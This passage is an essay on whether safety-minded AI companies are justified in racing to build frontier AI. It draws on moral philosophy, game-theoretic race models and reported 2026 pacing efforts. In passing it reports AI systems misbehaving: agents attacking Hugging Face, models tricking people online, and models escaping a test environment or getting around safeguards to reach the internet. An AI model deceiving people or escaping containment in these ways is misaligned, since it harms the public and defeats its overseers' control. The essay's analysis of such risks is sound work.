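In one version of the argument, the worse builder is a country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also thinks building it too fast is reckless, so he wants a middle way in which careful companies succeed commercially and push their rivals to compete on safety.

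A company deciding whether to abstain from building AI cannot fully count both the loss of cures and the advantage to authoritarian governments as reasons against abstaining. If nobody else would build AI, abstaining loses the cures but gives those governments no advantage, while if somebody else would, most of the cures will probably arrive anyway.

The danger from authoritarian powers is a reason for democracies not to stop building AI altogether, which is different from a reason for Anthropic to build it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with Chinese developers. To defend its existence, Anthropic has to claim that it is more careful than they are.

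Many of Anthropic's staff believe this. Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, says the company began with the sincere belief that the world would be better off if the people developing human-level AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team there and left in the summer of 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the company's existence made the world better.

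Bengio rejects both versions of this argument. He complains that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy AI morally, and he thinks that no company, American or Chinese, is ready to build it safely. At most one company can be the most careful, so most of the companies that believe they are must be wrong. But two unprepared companies can still differ in how dangerous they are, and whether that difference justifies building depends on its size.

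### A test for the careful company

Suppose that a careful company is deciding whether to join a race between less careful ones. Without it, the risk of catastrophe is o. If it joins, there is a probability s that its systems shape the outcome, in which case the risk is u. Its entry also speeds up the race, which adds a risk of a. The total risk with the careful company is then

s × u + (1 − s) × o + a

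and this is lower than o only if

s(o − u) > a

Suppose a company has a 25% chance of shaping the outcome, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if it does and 20% if its rivals do. Its entry lowers the total risk by a quarter of five percentage points, from 20% to 18.75%, before counting any acceleration. If its entry also adds one point by speeding up the race, the total is 19.75%, and the company still does slightly more good than harm. If it adds two points, the total is 20.75%, and the company should have stayed out.

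The most acceleration that a careful company can cause before it does more harm than good is, in percentage points:

| Chance of shaping the outcome | 1 point safer than rivals | 5 points safer | 15 points safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

These limits are small. If each extra year of safety research would remove a tenth of the remaining risk, ending the race about seven months sooner would add roughly 1.25 percentage points of risk. That would cancel the expected benefit from a company that was five points safer than its rivals and had a one-in-four chance of shaping the outcome.

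A careful company can also make its rivals safer. Carlsmith lists ways a frontier developer is unusually well placed to help, such as studying alignment on the most advanced models and publishing the results, demonstrating frightening behaviour in models, setting good industry norms, and advocating the right regulations and pauses. These benefits reduce a, and could in principle make it negative. He thinks they outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also distrusts stories in which Anthropic cripples its business to do such things.

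The formula favours the careful company because it assumes that a single developer shapes the outcome. If several companies build superintelligence and any one of them could cause a catastrophe alone, a careful newcomer adds to the danger. If two companies have independent risks of 20% and 15%, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 32%. In that case, the newcomer helps only if its success stops others from building dangerous systems or helps people defend against them.

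### How little anyone knows about the numbers

Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these quantities. A company's chance of shaping the outcome depends on whether it is ahead at the critical moment, and on whether being ahead matters if its rivals are only months behind. It also depends on whether the company would still control its own systems or a government would take over.

Having a careful company build the technology instead of a careless one may reduce the risk only slightly. If alignment is easy, a careless company will probably manage it too, and if no one can solve it, care won't help. Care matters most when the problem is hard but solvable. Carlsmith says that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan, and describes the best plan he knows of as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem.

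Anthropic's record is better than OpenAI's, but nobody can quantify by how much. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and notes that Anthropic's models have tricked people on the internet. Amodei says Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. In 2026 Anthropic also abandoned a unilateral pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Such a pledge is one of the things that would make a careful company safer than its rivals.

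Acceleration is the hardest to measure, because nobody can rerun the past five years without Anthropic. Zarkesh thinks it has been substantial, according to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on his letter. He says Anthropic's advances pressure OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. They may also help Chinese developers through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

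A company that stays just behind the leaders does little to speed up the race, but it is also less likely to shape the outcome. Suppose it has a 10% chance of shaping the outcome as a follower and a 40% chance as a leader, and that the risk of catastrophe is five percentage points lower if it does so than if a rival does. Taking the lead then raises its expected benefit from 0.5 to 2 points of reduced risk. It should take the lead only if pushing rivals to move faster adds less than 1.5 points of risk.

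The company making the estimates also has a reason to think badly of its rivals, because it can justify building only if they are dangerous. 杨 reports Zarkesh's example of OpenAI voluntarily publishing data on how its models were learning during training. Zarkesh thought Anthropic was more inclined to see this as a competitive tactic than as a sincere attempt to cooperate. If OpenAI really was becoming more careful, Anthropic would have had to reconsider whether its own advances were doing any good.

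### The chemist and the weapons laboratory

Even a company that passes this test might be wrong to build. Philosophers have argued about this since Bernard Williams described a chemist called George in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague points out that the laboratory will continue without him and the post would otherwise go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal.

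If only the consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams thinks this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. George has built his life around certain commitments, and Williams calls it an attack on his integrity to expect him to set them aside because of what another chemist would do.

The equivalent worry for an AI company is that its worst rival ends up setting its moral standards. The more reckless its competitors are, the more a company can justify with the replaceability argument. A company whose AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe can't use the argument to justify building it when a rival's AI has a 14% chance, but the company's case improves if the rival fires its safety team.

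But much more is at stake than in George's laboratory. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1.25 percentage points would save about 100 million lives in expectation, and avoiding complicity seems a poor reason to let that many people die. Williams himself described a case like this, in which soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to release nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, though he denies that this is obvious.

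Jim knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, while an AI company can only guess roughly what its rivals would do. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, whereas the people the company puts at risk have not asked it to build anything.

Jonathan Glover defends the importance of consequences in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He begins by noting that if "someone else will do it" were enough of an excuse by itself, hardly any job would be wrong, because there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

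Glover argues that people who say they make no difference have usually overlooked some effects of their choice. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can do something more useful instead. Refusing on principle can also slightly change what other scientists think of such work, whereas a rejected applicant who wanted the job would only complain about the shortage of posts. Someone who takes the job can still campaign against the weapons, but will look like a hypocrite. Glover grants that these effects may not matter much for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, but they would have mattered a great deal for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell.

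Anthropic is much more like Russell than like the obscure scientist, because governments and journalists pay attention to what it does and its staff could do a lot of other safety work. Carlsmith feels worse about the future when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, but he adds that a fair comparison must include what its employees would do instead.

Glover also argues that small contributions to a large harm still count. He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit has done any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers are just as hungry. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises Glover's conclusion, the principle of divisibility, which treats each person's share of such a harm as a fraction of the total rather than as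 zero. If ten similar companies together make superintelligence arrive two years too soon, each is responsible for about a tenth of the damage, even if its own contribution is too small to notice.

Glover discusses a principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come to dominate the world, but not through me. He admires people who live by it, but thinks they can care too much about their own virtue. He recalls a story in *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman whose guardian angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire with an onion, the one thing she ever gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. It breaks and she falls back in. By Glover's standard, a company that really could lower the risk of extinction should not refuse to build the technology in order to feel innocent.

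### Harms that people do together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act that makes nothing worse by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The two shooters are the smallest group who could have saved the victim by all acting differently.

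By that reasoning, frontier developers could together be responsible for a catastrophe that none of them could have prevented alone, and none could defend itself by saying it made no difference. A developer might have a defence if it made the catastrophe less likely, since Parfit says only that contributing to a joint harm may be wrong. A company that actually lowers the risk is more like someone who joins a gang to sabotage it.

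Christopher Kutz goes further in *Complicity* (2000). His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the city would still have burned if any one crew had been absent. Kutz holds each airman accountable because he intentionally took part in what the group was doing, whether or not his own bombs made a difference.

Kutz's view applies most clearly inside a company, where thousands of people share the aim of producing the next model. It is harder to apply to the industry, because Anthropic and OpenAI are not trying to do anything together, and each might be glad if the other stopped. Kutz assigns a weaker kind of accountability to people whose uncoordinated actions add up to a harm, as with pollution, and a race between companies looks more like this second case.

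Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), think complicity comes in degrees and is sometimes justified. How bad it is depends on how serious the main wrong is, how much the accomplice contributes, what they know, and whether they share the wrongdoer's purpose. They discuss relief workers in refugee camps after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The killers controlled the camps and took some of the aid, but leaving would have abandoned many innocent people. Some organisations left and others stayed. Lepora and Goodin allow that staying could be the right choice even though it made the workers complicit.

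An AI company is directly responsible for what it builds itself, and it is an accomplice when its methods or products help others build something dangerous. If Zarkesh is right that Chinese developers progress faster by distilling Anthropic's models, Anthropic is now knowingly contributing to a risk it says it wants to prevent. Lepora and Goodin's approach would let Anthropic continue if it did enough good, but Anthropic would have to keep its contribution to the risk as small as possible and regularly review whether to stop.

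### Three companies founded by worried people

AI developers have already acted on the replaceability argument several times. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A year later Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought the company in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email later made public through a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic because they wanted a company that took safety more seriously.

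Critics say that each of these companies sped up the race it was worried about. DeepMind's successes helped convince Google and others that human-level AI was worth pursuing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Google had merged its two main AI laboratories to compete. Anthropic gave both companies another strong rival. Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in accelerating AI, and cites Dario Amodei's work on OpenAI's early GPT models as an example.

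The founders of each new company took the existing ones as given, and their own company then became a reason for the next group to start another. The prediction that "someone else will build it" was therefore partly self-fulfilling. When Altman emailed Musk, the developers he wanted to beat included DeepMind, which already had founders who worried about extinction. A worried founder estimating how much a new company will speed up the race should include the companies that others will found in response.

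Anthropic also became less reluctant to advance AI capabilities. Zarkesh says it was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see advancing the frontier as desirable. He thinks the company's good intentions contributed to this. People who believe their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and they can more easily justify compromising on safety.

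The companies can reasonably reply that large technology firms would probably have built such models without any help from people worried about extinction, perhaps a few years later and with much less safety research. Chips were getting cheaper, and in 2017 Google researchers published the design behind most of today's language models. Anthropic can also point out that it had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but delayed releasing it, partly for fear of starting a race. A few months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and started one.

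Amodei adds that time was less valuable then. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones, and he compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, speeding up AI in its early years did little harm. But he also says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By his reasoning, then, Anthropic does much more harm by bringing those models a month closer now than it would have in 2023.

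According to 杨, even Zarkesh credits Anthropic with doing important alignment research, advancing the debate about regulation and raising public awareness. The evidence does not show whether these achievements outweigh the acceleration, but it does show that founders tend to underestimate how many competitors they will provoke. A worried person thinking of founding another frontier developer should probably assume that the "someone worse would build it anyway" argument fails.

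A company that already exists cannot undo the acceleration it has caused, so it should compare the future effects of continuing with those of stopping. It could have been wrong to start and still be right to continue, although its history gives outsiders a reason to distrust its estimates.

### Do bad circumstances excuse the builder?

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants its models to have, acknowledges that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. In the same passage, Anthropic calls its strategy a bet that taking part and trying to shape AI is better than abstaining. It says that competition, limited time and immature science constrain its efforts, but adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

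The admission appears in a section on Claude's wellbeing, where Anthropic then apologises to Claude for any unnecessary harm it causes, if Claude is the kind of being that can be harmed. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of that section. He had been blunter about the risk to people in an essay two months earlier, writing that in a wiser, more prudent and more coordinated world, no company would be allowed to develop superintelligence given what anyone now knows.

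Lawyers distinguish a justification from an excuse. Someone who breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard is justified, because breaking in was the right thing to do. Someone who commits a robbery because a gang is threatening their children did something wrong, but may be excused because they could hardly have done otherwise. Anthropic has no excuse of this kind, because losing customers to OpenAI is not duress. Nobody is threatening its founders, who could close the company and remain rich.

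Anthropic therefore needs a justification, and circumstances can provide one. What a country should do about its own nuclear weapons depends on whether other countries have them. Similarly, a careful AI company might be right to build when other developers are reckless, even though it would be wrong to build if they were careful. But the existence of reckless rivals isn't enough, because Anthropic still has to show that it removes more risk than it adds.

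Anthropic also has to consider its own contribution to the race. Many American criminal codes limit the defence of necessity for people who recklessly created the emergency. Anthropic did not create the race, but it is now one of the main competitors, and its advances add to the commercial pressure that it regrets.

Someone who says they are acting badly only because the world is badly organised should try to organise it better. Carlsmith accepts this. He thinks Anthropic should be ready to support efforts to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn entirely to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with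 and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. A company that believes the replaceability argument should mean such promises, because the argument gives it no reason to beat an equally careful rival.

### What would happen if one company stopped?

The replaceability argument usually assumes that if one company stops, its rivals will carry on as before, and some critics think this assumption is its weakest point. Companies almost never give up a business worth billions for moral reasons, let alone for fear it could kill everyone. If Anthropic did, politicians might find the danger much harder to dismiss, and employees at OpenAI and Google would have to explain to their friends why they were staying.

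Rivals may also depend on the leaders more than the argument suggests. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Other developers had been exploring similar ideas, but they invested far more heavily once OpenAI showed that the method worked. If leading companies often show the others what is worth trying, losing one would slow everyone down.

Glover explains how one refusal can lead to others through what he calls a spiral. Each person's choice changes what the next person does, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. He warns that usually nobody can tell in advance where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow. One company's withdrawal might lead others to hold back, or its rivals might hire its staff and take over its customers within a month.

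Carlsmith doubts that Anthropic can rely on others to follow its example. He considers the idea that a company should act on whatever policy it would want everyone in its position to adopt, and replies that some developers plan to continue whatever anyone else does, so acting on such a policy would not restrain them. This is a good reason not to expect everyone to stop, but a company can still influence some of its rivals.

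Even a small chance that stopping would influence others matters, because the benefit of building is also small. Suppose that a careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1.25 percentage points by staying in the race, before counting acceleration, and that stopping would create a 10% chance of a wider slowdown that cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Stopping would lower the expected risk by one point, so the company should stay only if the risk it adds by speeding up the race is less than a quarter of a point.

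The effect on rivals would depend on how the company stopped. Rotblat left the atomic bomb project under orders not to say why, and no one followed him. A company that hoped to change its rivals' behaviour would have to explain its reasons publicly, preferably while it was still successful, so that nobody mistook its decision for a business failure.

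## Can rivals who all fear the outcome slow down together?

A company that stops alone can only hope its rivals will follow. If they all slowed down at once, none would have to fall behind. Many people in the industry now want this. They call it pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. But each company might gain by racing ahead while the others hold back.

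### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to pace or race. Superintelligence is a prize worth 1 to whichever company builds it first, and a catastrophe costs each of them L. A company gets the prize only if no catastrophe occurs. The other figures are invented:

- If both pace, they have equal chances of the prize, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%.
- If only one races, it wins nine times in ten, and the risk is 15%.
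- If both race, they have equal chances again, and the risk is 20%.

When both pace, each company has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then a 50% chance of winning, so the prize is worth 0.475 to it. It also expects to lose 0.05 × L. The same arithmetic gives a company's expected value in the other cases:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company paces | 0.475 − 0.05L | 0.085 − 0.15L |
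| Company races | 0.765 − 0.15L | 0.4 − 0.2L |

If its rival paces, a company gains 0.29 by racing but adds ten percentage points of risk, so racing is better only if L is below 2.9. If its rival races, the company gains 0.315 by racing too and adds five points of risk, so racing is better if L is below 6.3.

If L is below 2.9, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, although both would be better off if both paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If L is between 2.9 and 6.3, each company should do what the other does. If L is above 6.3, each should pace even if its rival races.

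A company with an L of 6.3 would accept a 14% chance of catastrophe to be otherwise certain of winning. Few people who think catastrophe means the death of everyone they know would take that bet. In Jones's model, someone with a standard aversion to risk would accept at most a 7.1% chance of extinction for infinite wealth, which corresponds to an L of about 13. Longer lives would justify more risk, but the loser would presumably get the new medicines too, so longer lives are not part of the prize for winning. If developers mean what they say about extinction, greed alone should not make them race in this game.

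Rivals who all fear the outcome might still race because they don't trust each other. At an L of 4, a company should slow down only if it thinks its rival is at least 51% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 94% at an L of 3 and falls to 5% at an L of 6.

Developers may also doubt that their own pacing would help. In the game, one company's restraint cuts the risk from 20% to 15% even if the other races. If the company thinks its restraint would cut the risk only to 19.5%, the upper threshold rises from 6.3 to about 64. If it thinks its restraint would raise the risk to 21%, by letting a more careless company win, it should race when its rival races, however much it fears extinction, but still pace when its rival paces. Two companies that each consider themselves the careful one could therefore both race, even though both fear the outcome and would gladly slow down together.

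*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's research institute said it expected the company to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". The institute thought that a pause by one developer alone would mostly change who was in front.

### Close races and bitter rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, has a more general model, in which any number of teams compete. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

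A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows how capable the others are and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. If the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can be perfectly safe, because the second team would rather lose to a safe winner than win with a dangerous system.

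More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Less obviously, information about capabilities also raises the risk. For two teams with full enmity, whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk averages 67%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has to give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead.

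In this model, the race is dangerous when leads are small, as they are in frontier AI. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Enmity may be easier to change than the size of the leads. A company could promise to share the profits of winning or, as OpenAI did in its 2018 charter, to help a careful rival that gets close first.

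The teams in the model cannot make agreements, and what they learn about each other is how capable they are, so the result about information does not show that letting inspectors into AI companies would be harmful. In the two-company game, evidence that a rival is keeping a promise to slow down has the opposite effect from information about capability, because it makes pacing less risky. Inspectors would therefore do best to report whether a company is keeping its promises while revealing as little as possible about how far ahead it is.

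### The most optimistic developer decides

A slowdown can also fail when nobody is greedy or hostile. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a certain action alone. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates are wrong. The action happens if even one member thinks it is a good idea, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

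Suppose that launching superintelligence would be a mistake, and that each developer able to launch it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 10% with one developer, 41% with five, and 65% with ten. Adding developers raises the danger even if each new one is as careful as the rest.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others think, for instance by acting only if most of the group agrees. A developer about to launch should ask why its rivals have held back. Their restraint is evidence that the developer has made a mistake if they had the same ability and decided it was too dangerous, but not if they merely lacked the computing power. Following the majority won't help if most developers make the same mistake, which is a real possibility when they train their models in similar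 ways.

### What the companies said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

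The signatories wanted mechanisms for slowing down later, rather than a slowdown now, and wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and called for coordination to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. His proposal seems reasonable, since several signatories ran the companies or their research.

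Amodei went beyond the statement on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

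1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

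Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman replied the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Hassabis thought that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

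Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top", in which competition pushes companies towards safer practice. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always became much more interested in those practices. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this pattern. But evaluators don't necessarily slow a company down, so OpenAI gave up much less by matching that promise than it would have by matching a long delay.

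### What they trained and released

OpenAI had already slowed down before Amodei's essay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI was responding to its own failures, but it did interrupt training.

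Later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would be longer if safety had not improved enough by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

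Companies kept releasing new models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. By 17 November, Epoch reported, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and all four came out after Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan. The testing company Artificial Analysis titled its November report on the model *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

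Releases are an imperfect measure of pacing, because companies may have trained these models before September, and Amodei had said that progress would "still seem fast". Training delays are better evidence, and six weeks is a meaningful sacrifice for a company that leads by only a few months. But a six-week delay is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. The evaluation group METR, which reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving at twice its old speed would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as before.

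Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says this offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control and that no progress happens during the waiting periods, in which case the promise would delay that loss by 84 days.

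Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He wants governments to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. On Häggström's assumptions, that would add 12 to 18 months, which might be enough. Anthropic's unilateral promise falls well short of what its chief executive considers useful.

Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their rivals do. In the two-company game, he would be right if L were above 6.3 and one company's pacing lowered the risk. Amodei's November essay is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier offer. Anthropic's institute had said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause, but Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling a pause infeasible would be consistent with the offer if he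 thought rivals would never verifiably join in, but calling it undesirable makes it less clear that Anthropic would pause if they did.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as confidence in safety grows. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The companies had not yet agreed on a common limit. In October Altman had described three proposals that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree.

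### Could an agreement be illegal?

American courts are very suspicious of agreements between rivals to produce less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without hearing any justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that limits on output are a classic example, and that a joint pause looks like such a limit because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

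Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

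How the companies arrange a pause makes a large difference to the legal risk. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once the developers had dealt with the danger. Felstead assesses several versions of this scheme, as well as a pause required by law:

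| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Little | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a formal agreement | One company's failed test still halts another's work |
| The companies sign a formal agreement | High | A court might refuse to consider safety at all |
| Congress requires pauses at set thresholds | Very little | Congress has to pass a law |

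The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. The fear of a lawsuit is realistic. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, someone had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit claims that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

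Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. The European Union could not grant a similar waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. By "moat-digging," the administration means that the leading companies want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

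A company that would slow down if its rivals did can consistently want both a law that binds them and permission to make a deal with them, since it needs one or the other. But a cartel would ask for the same permission, so Ferguson is right not to treat the request as proof of good intentions.

Antitrust law does not excuse a company from taking safety measures on its own. Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the law may deter even joint safety testing. But a company can delay its own model or give evaluators access to it without a rival's permission. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

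### Catching a company that cheats

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, called on all AI developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead explains that none could be confident the others would pause too.

Even imperfect inspection could help a great deal. Suppose that L is 2 in the two-company game. Racing secretly while the other company paces is worth 0.465 if undetected, compared with 0.375 for keeping the agreement, so each company is tempted to cheat. But if the rival catches the cheat early enough to start racing too, both get 0. Keeping the agreement is then better as long as the chance of getting caught in time is above about 19%. Inspection has to be more reliable when companies fear catastrophe less. At an L of 1, the chance would have to be above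 46%.

An inspector who only counted chips could not tell whether a company was breaking a 14-day rule by letting a new model help its researchers. Someone inside the company would have to check. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they find. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving shows that outsiders can learn a lot about a company that cooperates. A company that wanted to cheat would share less, so a binding agreement would need to guarantee access that the company could not withdraw.

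The companies also have to agree on what they are checking. Anthropic's institute wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". When flu researchers paused their work in 2012, they had not agreed on how the pause would end.

### How long can America slow down without China?

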